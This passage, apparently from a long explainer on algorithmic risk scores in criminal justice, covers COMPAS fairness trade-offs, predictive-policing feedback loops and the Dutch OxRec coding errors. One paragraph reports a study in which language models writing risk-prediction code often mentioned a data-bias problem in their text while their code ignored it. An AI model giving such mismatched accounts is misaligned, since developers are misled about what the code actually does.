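Singh and Castillo made a similar comparison in Catalonia. They trained a set of boosted decision trees and a simple points score on more than 10,000 releases, about ten times as many as RisCanvi used. They also tried a cautious rule that rated each person on 78 similar points scores, all selected for small gaps in error rates between groups, and used the lowest result.

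| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Boosted trees | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Simple points score | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 points scores | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The points score did about as well as the trees, which weakens the case for using a model that prisoners and staff cannot follow. Both flagged far more of the people who returned to prison than RisCanvi did, but they also wrongly flagged more than 40% of those who stayed out. Some of that difference comes from RisCanvi's high threshold for flagging someone, so the new models' advantage in ranking people is probably smaller than it looks in the table.

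For most people, the result did not depend on the arbitrary choice between the 78 equally good scores, even though the scores weighted the facts very differently. Two scores picked at random gave the same answer 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most of the others were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo argue that the prisoner should get the benefit of the doubt in such cases, which is what the cautious rule does.

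### What an arrest leaves out

All these figures depend on how reoffending is recorded. Someone on parole who commits a burglary and is never caught counts as a success for the parole board and as an error for any tool that rated him high risk. When the measure is arrest, someone arrested by mistake counts as a reoffender. An arrest is also easier to obtain than a conviction, because no court has yet examined the evidence.

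Measuring reoffending by returns to prison avoids some of these problems but creates others. Singh and Castillo note that people sometimes finish one sentence and then return to prison for a crime they committed before it began. To separate these cases from new offending, the researchers needed detailed legal rules, which they refined with officials at the Catalan justice department until the results matched the officials' own labels. It also takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended, so the newest reliable data cover people released at least five years ago.

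Errors in the recorded outcome do the most harm when they differ between groups. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police catch 60% of the offenders in one neighbourhood and 30% in the other. The arrest rates will be 18% and 9%. A model trained on these arrests will score people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and its scores will appear perfectly calibrated when checked against arrests.

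Drug offences are a real example. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's observation that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for them. Showing that this ratio reflects a difference in behaviour would require evidence from outside police records.

### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

A defendant in jail awaiting trial cannot miss court or commit a burglary, so nobody learns what he would have done if released. Developers usually train bail tools on released defendants, and researchers test the tools on similar people. The results may not hold for jailed defendants if judges detained them for reasons missing from the records.

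Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 who seem settled and sober, and police later arrest 12 of them, or 20%. A model trained on these cases gives everyone with that record a 20% risk. The true risk for the whole group also depends on how many of the 40 detained defendants would have been arrested if released, which the data don't show. It is 32% if half of them would have been, but 20% if the judge's impressions had no predictive value.

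Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out what must be true before outcomes under one decision can stand in for everyone's. Applied to bail, the equation is:

P(arrest if released | facts) = P(arrest | facts, released)

Released people's outcomes can be used to estimate what people kept in custody would have done only if two conditions hold. Among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's decision must be unrelated to what they would do if released, and some people with every combination of facts for which the model makes a prediction must have been released. Louisiana's parole rule breaks the second condition because the state no longer paroles anyone with a moderate or high score, so it will have no new parole outcomes from which to learn whether those people would have reoffended.

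Supervision and treatment can distort a model's scores in the same way. If drug treatment keeps high-risk people out of trouble, a model that has no data on the treatment will rate them as low-risk based on their records. If an agency then withdraws the treatment, arrests may go up.

Developers who use language models to write their software may not get a warning that past decisions have affected the outcomes in their data. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to build risk predictors from child-welfare, health-care and employment data with this problem. Without guidance, the five newest models wrote code that dealt with it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care ones. Often, the accompanying text mentioned the problem but the code didn't address it. With full instructions, almost all responses were correct.

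### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's 2016 investigation made racial fairness the central issue in this field. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of thousands of Broward County defendants with their arrests over the next two years, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
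|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

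Northpointe (now Equivant) focused on the table's bottom row. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black people and 59% of white people had a new arrest, so those scores indicated roughly the same risk for both groups. The company argued that a fair score should work this way.

An error in ProPublica's data does not resolve the disagreement. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the published dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error lowers the positive predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

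### Why both standards cannot hold

Both sides had their numbers broadly right. They were measuring different things, and simple arithmetic links them.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who will have a new arrest is pN, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

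FPR = [p/(1−p)] · [(1−PPV)/PPV] · (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two terms are identical, so the false positive rates can be equal only if p is equal too. Suppose both groups have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35, but their base rates are 0.5 and 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 260 |
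| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
| No new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Nobody has treated the groups differently in this example. To lower group A's false positive rate to 29%, a developer must change either the share of flags that are correct or the share of future arrestees the tool catches. If the tool still catches 65% of future arrestees, 69% of its flags in group A must be correct, compared with 60% in group B, so the same flag would indicate a higher risk in group A. If 60% of the flags are still to be correct, the tool must miss 57% of group A's future arrestees instead of 35%.

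The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, if every flag is correct, or if the tool flags nobody. None of these conditions held in Broward County. ProPublica's figures imply that about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, though the data error inflates both percentages.

### Which standard should count?

Defenders of equal predictive value argue that if a high score meant a 60% risk for defendants of one race and a 69% risk for those of another, a judge would have to know a defendant's race to interpret it. Holsinger and colleagues share this view and regard unequal error rates as a mathematical consequence of unequal arrest rates, not as evidence of bias. But equal predictive value is a weak guarantee, because a tool could satisfy it while ignoring facts that distinguish low-risk black defendants from high-risk ones, as long as its average for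 each category was right.

Defenders of equal error rates argue that people who would not have reoffended should be equally likely to be wrongly flagged, whichever group they belong to. If such people are twice as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other, it doesn't help them that the flags are correct equally often in both groups. The National Institute of Justice used false positives to judge its fairness prize because a wrong label can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes.

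The false positive rate also has a weakness, because it depends on which people are scored. Suppose police arrest another 500 people from group A for trivial matters, and the tool correctly gives them all low scores. The false positive rate falls from 43% to 22%, although the same 217 people are still wrongly flagged and 500 more have an arrest record.

A more demanding standard requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. Wadsworth and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that the justice system is more likely to imprison black people for the same behaviour, so a score should not count that against them. They trained one network to predict reoffending and a second to guess the defendant's race from the first one's output, and penalised the first whenever the second guessed correctly. The gap between the shares of black and white defendants flagged fell from 21 percentage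 points to two, and the gaps in both error rates fell to two points or less. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.70, but the scores were slightly less well calibrated by race than those of COMPAS.

This suggests that developers can narrow the gaps without losing much accuracy. The Catalan results also suggest this, since the cautious rule had small gaps in error rates by age, sex and nationality and ranked among the most accurate models. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) relies on a similar point, that many models can be equally accurate for the same task. A developer can often choose a fairer one. Whichever model the developer chooses, equalizing error rates will still make predictive value unequal when base rates differ.

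The best choice also depends on how officials use the score. False positives matter most when a score can keep someone in prison, but when it decides who gets a place on a job programme, the tool harms the people it wrongly leaves out.

Unequal measurement complicates all these positions, because the base rates, error rates and predictive values are all calculated from arrests. In the example of groups A and B, if police catch 90% of offenders in group A but only 75% in group B, and never arrest an innocent person, the real offending rates are about 56% and 53%. Most of the ten-point gap in arrests therefore comes from policing. Flagged people are arrested at the same rate in both groups, but about 67% of those in group A offended, compared with 80% in group B, so the same flag understates the risk in group B by more.

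*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* goes further and says there is no empirical evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. If that is right, enforcement largely produces the different base rates that make the fairness standards conflict. Arrest data cannot confirm or refute this, because they do not separate offending from the chance of getting caught.

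One response is to predict only serious violence. Arrests probably reflect actual offending more closely for serious violence than for drugs, because victims and witnesses are more likely to call the police. But serious violence is rare, and in Broward County only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged for violent reoffending were later arrested for a violent crime.

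## What happens when a model learns from records that policing produced?

Arrest data depend partly on where police look, so a forecast that sends officers to one street instead of another can change the data. If the model is then retrained on what those officers found, its predictions have shaped its own training data, a process called a feedback loop.

### Crimes committed, reported and discovered

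Some crimes enter police records because a victim or witness reports them, and others because an officer on patrol discovers them. Many are never recorded. Victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020, according to federal figures cited by The Markup. Police may also fail to record a reported crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

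Extra patrols may deter burglars, which reduces the number of burglaries committed and reported. But they may also increase recorded drug offences even if drug use stays the same, because an officer has to be present to find drugs in someone's pocket. The records can therefore show more crime in a place where only the policing has increased, even if nobody falsifies anything.

### How patrols can preserve a small difference

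Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the loop with a mathematical model and simulations, not a working police department. They imagined one officer, two districts and no reports from the public. The model is an urn containing a coloured ball for each past discovery, with one colour per district. It works like this:

1. The department starts with ten recorded discoveries, six from district A and four from district B. In both districts, a visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime.
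2. Each day the department picks one record at random and sends its officer to the district named on it. On the first day, A has a 60% chance of a visit.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds a record for that district. On the first day, the chance of a new record is 6% for A and 4% for B.
4. The department repeats this every day. On average, new records arrive in the old ratio of six to four, so it never learns that the districts have equal crime rates.

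In any single run, chance moves the ratio most at the start, when each discovery is added to few other records. A's share eventually settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution, here with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the officer instead tossed a fair coin each morning, the new discoveries would approach an even split.

When the crime rates differ, the gap grows. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If B has a share s of the existing records, its expected share of new ones is:

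0.11s / [0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)]

District B's share of new discoveries is larger than its share of existing records whenever both districts have some records. With half the records, B produces 52.4% of new discoveries, which is its true share of crime. With 60% of the records, it produces 62.3%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol, although it has only slightly more crime than A.

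The feedback loop can take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records and police make one visit a day, District B's share would take more than 180 years to rise from 50% to 60%, ignoring chance. The loop works faster when crime rates are further apart, or when the program discards old records, as PredPol did by using only those from the past year.

Ensign and colleagues' correction keeps fewer discoveries from places that officers visit often. After each discovery, the department draws a second record at random and adds the new discovery only if that record names the other district. A district that gets 90% of the visits therefore keeps only 10% of its discoveries. Suppose old records send the officer to A on 900 of 1,000 days:

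| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of a discovery per visit | 10% | 11% |
| Expected discoveries | 90 | 11 |
| Share kept | 10% | 90% |
| Expected discoveries kept | 9 | 9.9 |

In the raw discoveries, A appears to have eight times as much crime as B, but the correction restores the true ratio of 10 to 11. The department could instead keep every discovery and divide each one by its district's share of visits, which wastes less data. Both methods require the department to know how often officers visited each place, and officers must sometimes visit places with low forecasts.

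Reports from the public weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts no matter where the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. But when the researchers simulated a year of patrols using PredPol's own formula, the forecasts varied widely between runs and remained vulnerable to runaway feedback even with many public reports. After they corrected the discoveries, the forecasts fluctuated around the true ratio.

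### Drug arrests in Oakland

The best-known demonstration of the problem is also a simulation, though it used real arrest records. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the demographics of Oakland, California, to estimate how many people used drugs in each part of the city. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

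Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. The model was only reproducing a pattern already in the records, so this result did not involve a feedback loop. To test for one, they assumed that officers would record 20% more crime in the places the model targeted, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The forecasts then placed more and more of the expected crime in the places already targeted.

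No officer followed these forecasts, and the 20% was an assumption. The health survey also measured drug use, not street dealing, which residents may ask police to stop. Where dealing was visible could explain some of the difference in arrests, though it seems unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference.

### Do victims' reports solve the problem?

PredPol's developers replied that their software did not use drug offences or arrests. Chief executive Brian MacDonald told The Markup that the data came from victims, and that a victim of burglary or car theft is "likely to file a police report". This is a good answer to the Oakland simulation, which used only drug crimes, because victims can discover a burglary whether or not police have patrolled nearby.

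*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, also relied on offences whose reporting depends less on whether police are nearby. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that officers in the experiment made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. Patrols like these give a model very few arrests to learn from.

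Victims report crime at different rates in different places. Akpinar and colleagues simulated the consequences using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, where the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts. They generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey, removed the unreported ones, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day, the model chose the 50 kilometre-wide map squares with the highest predicted crime.

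The district of Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. The model gave it about 20% as many hot spots as its true crime warranted. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126% as many hot spots as it should have. On average, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A simple moving average of past crime produced similar errors, so uneven reporting caused them, not PredPol's particular formula.

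Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true number, but the model often chose the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate does not show where in the district the unreported crimes happened.

This simulation had no feedback loop, because patrols affected neither crime nor reporting. It shows that a department that avoids a loop by using victims' reports can still send patrols to the wrong places. The federal figure of less than a third covers all property crime, including minor thefts, so MacDonald may be right that most victims of burglary and car theft call the police. But a forecast depends more on whether victims in different neighbourhoods report at similar rates. MacDonald did not answer The Markup's questions about unequal reporting.

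Reporting rates can be lower in wealthy areas than in poor ones, as in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's richest districts. In the United States, federal surveys have found that white victims of violence are less likely to call the police than Black or Latino victims, and that people earning at least $50,000 a year report crime 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. Because of these differences, a model could send extra patrols to poorer neighbourhoods even if officers recorded every complaint fairly.

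Policing can also change whether people report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became much less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A model trained on those reports could have predicted less crime because residents had lost trust in the police, even if crime had not fallen.

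### Where PredPol sent patrols

In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol's deployed software had made for 38 American law enforcement agencies over nearly three years. They had found the predictions on an unsecured server. The software was more likely to predict crime in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents. In Elgin, Illinois, it made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for a low-income housing complex, compared with 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away.

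MacDonald said the software reflected reported crime and helped police protect the people most at risk. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether he was right, because there was no complete count of crime in these neighbourhoods. But the investigation cast doubt on his claim that the data came from victims, because departments supplied incidents reported by officers as well as the public. Elgin's deputy police chief said that incidents leading to arrests at the housing complex went into the algorithm along with 911 calls, and some of those arrests were for trespassing by people the complex had banned. Four agencies used the software to predict drug crime, against the company's advice.

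Places with many predictions also tended to have high arrest rates, but this doesn't show that the predictions caused the arrests. Elgin's police said they spent time at the complex because of other programmes. Of the 38 agencies, only Plainfield supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted boxes. The analysis therefore showed that the forecasts were unequal but couldn't determine whether they created a feedback loop.

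PredPol's founders had already found a similar disparity. In a 2018 paper, they calculated that the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white ones. They devised a version that distributed predictions more evenly but was less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald argued that adopting it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

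### Arrests by race in the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from the Los Angeles field trial to compare arrests on days when officers had boxes chosen by the model with arrests on days when they had boxes chosen by an analyst. The proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly. There were more arrests in the predicted places, but not after adjusting for the amount of crime there.

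Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the comparison between the model and analysts is a bigger limitation. If both relied on similarly skewed records, both could have skewed arrests in similar ways. The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop, because the model learned from records of both model days and analyst days. Any extra crimes that officers discovered on model days would have affected later forecasts for the whole division, instead of appearing as a difference between the two groups of days.

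### Longer simulations

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated patrol allocation over a longer period, using 105 combinations of assumptions about how police discover crime. Its measure of unequal patrol allocation between districts rose from an average of 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end. The discovery rate outside the predicted hot spots explained 69% of the variation in unfairness, while the rate inside them explained about 5%. A department might therefore best prevent a feedback loop by learning more about crime in the places it seldom patrols.

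She and her colleagues did not check their results against a real police department. They also assumed that police would discover at least 80% of crimes in hot spots, which seems very optimistic for burglary, so the size of the increase is less informative than the ranking of its causes.

Ordinary hot-spot maps can produce feedback loops too. Semsar, Waters and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026). They compared PredPol's formula with a map based on one month of data and a map based on a longer history. Of the three methods, PredPol divided patrols most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods, relative to crime, in six of eight scenarios. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under PredPol, in six under the one-month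 map and in three under the longer-term map.

In the simulation, PredPol's formula moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crime. The simulation assumed that crime records were complete and that patrols deterred no one, so it is not a forecast for Baltimore. But it suggests that replacing the software with an ordinary map might not remove the problem.

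### When is a loop likely, and what would show one?

A feedback loop can develop only if officers follow the forecasts, their presence adds records, and later forecasts use those records. It is most likely for offences that officers usually discover themselves, such as drug possession, especially if they rarely patrol outside the forecast areas. It should be much weaker for burglary and car theft, and nearly absent where officers ignore the forecasts, as in Plainfield.

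Patrols that deter crime can have the opposite effect, because the model ranks a box lower when fewer crimes are recorded there. Jabri found signs of both effects in her PredPol study. Serious crime fell, while calls about gunfire rose by a smaller amount, just over 0.5 per 1,000 delivered boxes. The forecasts used gunfire calls and most of the serious offences, so together these changes probably lowered the boxes' later scores. A department that forecast gunfire alone could have taken the extra calls as proof that it had chosen the right places.

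Feedback loops can also affect individuals. Chicago police searched the Strategic Subject List for suspects after shootings, and a resulting arrest for violence or a weapon could raise the arrested person's later score.

To detect a loop in the field, researchers would need the forecasts, GPS records of patrols, and a note on each crime record of whether it came from the public or an officer. They could then leave a random selection of high-ranking boxes off the patrol map for several months. A loop would be present if officers recorded more offences in the boxes they patrolled, and those records made later forecasts rank these boxes higher than the ones left off the map. Jabri's comparison of delivered and undelivered boxes came close to this test but had no record of patrols.

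A local survey of victims would help distinguish a rise in crime from a rise in recording, as long as it established where each crime happened. Surveys often establish only where the victim lives. Without a survey, a department could use the method in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026), which compares an area's crime records with those of similar areas. This can identify places with unusual reporting patterns, but it does not prove that crimes are missing from the records.

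## What goes wrong when a risk score is put into daily use?

Skewed records can mislead a model even when it works as designed. A model can also fail because the program officials use differs from the one its designers tested. That happened in the Netherlands, where the probation service began using OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism) in 2018. When government inspectors examined the code in 2025, they found that it had never calculated the risk of reoffending correctly. Their report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"; Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), also describes deeper problems that correct code would not have solved.

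### What OxRec calculates

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people. Their advice can affect whether a suspect stays in custody before trial, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a note for the responsible minister. Officers used the risk-scoring software OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. They answered 13 questions on matters such as age, length of detention, past violence, work, income, neighbourhood and drug use. OxRec then gave the probability of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two.

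It also converted the two-year figures into categories. According to the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms, medium risk of any reoffending starts at 30% and high risk at 50%. For violence, the thresholds are 10% and 30%. The results went into the officer's report to the court.

Each answer adds a weight to the person's total or subtracts one. In the formula for violence, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. OxRec is a Cox regression, a type of model that converts a total S into a probability like this:

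P = 1 − B^exp(S)

B is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend in the period. If B were 0.7, someone with a total of zero would have a 30% risk of reoffending, and adding 0.4117 to the total for drug misuse would raise that risk to about 42%.

### Three faults in the software

OxRec has separate formulas for people who have been detained and people who have not, because the two groups reoffend at different rates. Nearly half of former Dutch prisoners are back in contact with the justice system within two years, compared with about 34% of people given community service or probation supervision, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026). The software had the two formulas swapped, so its estimates were too low for detained people and too high for everyone else.

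The software's second fault was to treat anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. This would have applied the wrong formula to them, but the swap cancelled the error.

| Group | Formula intended | Formula used |
|---|---|---|
| Not detained | Non-detained | Detained |
| Detained for under six months | Detained | Detained |
| Detained for six months or more | Detained | Non-detained |

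The third fault was a wrong weight for drug problems in the formula for any reoffending. The software used 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowers the estimated rate of reoffending among drug users by about 6%. Someone whose risk should have been 40% would get roughly 38% and stay in the medium category, but someone who should have been at 51% would get about 49% and move from high to medium.

The probation service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament. Unless the service fixed the six-month rule at the same time, people with short detentions would have started being scored with the wrong formula, after seven years of being scored with the right one by accident. The letter mentions other adjustments but doesn't list them.

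### How many scores were wrong?

To estimate the effect, the inspectorate took every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did. It then checked whether the two results fell into the same category.

| Category from the faulty version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
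|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the categories for any reoffending were therefore wrong. The share was lower for violence, about 6%, because the formulas for detained and non-detained people differ less for violent crime. The inspectorate's press release, which Privacy-Web reposted as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, put the share of wrong assessments at about a quarter, but the report's figure is 21%.

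These are percentages of combinations, so they do not show how many real people got the wrong category. The simulation counted each combination once, however rare it is in practice. Severe mental illness, for example, is a yes-or-no factor in the original tool, so it should be present in half the combinations. But OxRec's developer, Seena Fazel, says no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have such an illness.

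The weighting can matter a lot. Suppose a fault changed the category for 40% of the combinations with severe mental illness and 2% of those without it. The simulation would report 21%, but if 3% of real people had the illness, only about 3% of all real people would be in the wrong category. The difference between the simulated and true shares is unlikely to be that large, because the swapped formulas affected people with and without mental illness. The true share could also be higher than 21% if common combinations were affected more often than rare ones.

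Even the finding that most errors were underestimates may not hold for real cases. The software had four possible answers for length of detention, and three of them were six months or longer. If the simulation used each answer equally often, three-quarters of its simulated people were in the group whose risk the swap lowered. That may explain why 75% of the estimates for any reoffending were too low. A service that mainly assesses people with little or no time in detention could have overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it.

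The simulation also counted the effect of two factors that the Dutch version leaves out, so the 21% is not purely due to programming mistakes, as the ministry's letter suggests. One is whether the person has a migration background, which the probation service removed because using it would have discriminated directly on ethnic grounds. Part of the measured error therefore comes from comparing the Dutch tool with a version that the service could not properly have used.

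### The developer's reply

Fazel, who also led the 2022 review of sentencing tools, told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that the errors arose when the software was installed locally, without the original developers. He also argued that the inspectorate had overstated their effect. In his simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%.

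The two results may be closer than they look. For any reoffending, the inspectorate found that underestimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average and overestimates by 6.2. The average error was about five points, but the net difference was only about two because the overestimates partly cancelled the underestimates. Fazel did not say whether his 1% was a net figure, or whether it referred to any reoffending or only to violence, for which the inspectorate's average errors were also about one point.

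A small average does not help someone whose score was 15 points out, as some were in the inspectorate's simulation. The inspectorate's method is better for showing what could happen to an unusual person, but Fazel's was better for estimating the effect on the whole probation service, if his simulated people resembled its clients.

### Using a Swedish formula on Dutch people

Even with correct code, OxRec would still have used weights that its developers calculated from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch probation service also used it for people who had never been in prison, including suspects who had not been convicted.

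Before introducing the tool, the service asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish one, but reoffended less, so the original formula considerably overestimated their risk. The developers corrected this by multiplying all the probabilities by a constant so that the average matched Dutch reoffending rates.

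Fazel told NL Times that it was wrong to say the tool relied on old Swedish data, because his team had revised it for the Netherlands and published the results. The team did adjust the overall level of predicted risk, but the weights, which determine how much each fact counts, still came from the Swedish data. The adjustment also could not recover the lost AUC, because it left everyone's rank unchanged.

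Some of that loss may have come from changes in the questions, since 11 of the 13 variables were defined differently than in Sweden. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. These activities might be linked to lower reoffending too, but the Swedish weight for employment doesn't measure how strongly.

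The omitted factors caused a subtler problem. The software didn't record whether someone had a migration background, so it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for it, matching the share of Swedish prisoners who had one. If the full weight were 0.40, everyone would get 0.123, which is 0.277 too little for people with a migration background and 0.123 too much for everyone else. These errors balance out across the Swedish group, but each person's score still differs from what the original formula would give.

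The other omitted factor was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch test data did not include it, so the software scored everyone as having no such illness, and officers had no way to enter it. Severe mental illness had been associated with a higher risk in Sweden, so OxRec underestimated the risk for people who had it.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model without the missing factors, which changes all the other weights. Income and neighbourhood may then take over some of the influence of migration background. The inspectorate had already warned that these variables could lead to indirect discrimination.

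The probation service also uses three tools for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate found no mistakes in their code, but two of them, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, had never been validated in the Netherlands. The third, STATIC-99R, was tested there on data from 1995 to 2002 and had an AUC of 0.74, but nobody had checked its calibration. Its threshold for "high" risk is about 20%, while OxRec's is 50% for any reoffending and 30% for violence. Officers saw no percentage for STATIC-99R, so they could easily assume that "high" meant the same thing for both tools.

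### The suspension

The ministry and the probation service learned of the preliminary findings in mid-2025, but the service did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the government said pausing earlier would not have been responsible, because officers first needed new working arrangements. Officers now assess risk without the tool, for example by having a second officer check the advice.

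*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) reports that the government knows of no case in which the scores demonstrably led to an unjustly heavier punishment. This is weak reassurance, because the document also states that nobody can reconstruct what officers would have advised if the scores had been right. Officers were free to depart from the score, though it could influence their judgement.

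The service should be able to find out how many people were put in the wrong category. The inspectorate pointed out that the service could have retrained OxRec on data collected since 2018. If those data include the answers officers entered, the service could rescore them with the correct formula and compare the results with the original scores. This wouldn't show which sentences would have been different, but it would replace the simulation's 21% with a count of real cases.

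OxRec does not appear to be back in use. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed on 16 February 2026, lists it as "in development", with the Dutch validation being repeated. The probation service intends to bring it back after checking all the software, and the government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

### One disputed answer

A correctly installed tool can still give a wrong score if someone enters a wrong answer. In 2016 the New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a good record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler wrote in 2017 that he checked his form and found an answer he believed was wrong. The assessor had marked him as appearing to have notable disciplinary problems, although he had not broken a prison rule in about ten years.

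The question was open to interpretation because it asked for an impression and did not say how far back the assessor should look. Rodríguez could not get the answer changed. He also could not show the board how much the answer affected his risk score, or whether it counted at all, because the weights are secret. He was released on parole in 2017.

By contrast, the inspectors could identify a weight of 0.512 in OxRec as a mistake because the developers had published the correct one. If OxRec's formula had been secret, the inspectors would have needed the developers' help to find the error.

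### Errors in PATTERN

The US federal prison system was quicker to find mistakes in its own tool, PATTERN, partly because the First Step Act requires the Justice Department to review it every year. In 2021 researchers working for the department found coding and scoring errors in it. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people had ended up in the wrong risk category. A prisoner close to release could stay in prison longer if rated medium risk instead of low.

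The department introduced a corrected version, but some problems remained. The review also found that PATTERN overestimated the risk of any reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, relative to white prisoners, and underestimated the risk of violence for some groups. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed these errors, because they were in how well the scores fitted different groups.

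### When the world changes and the score does not

Even an accurate risk score goes out of date as the relationship between the facts the model uses and the outcome it predicts changes. This change, called drift, can happen because crime falls, police change whom they arrest, or a new policy works.

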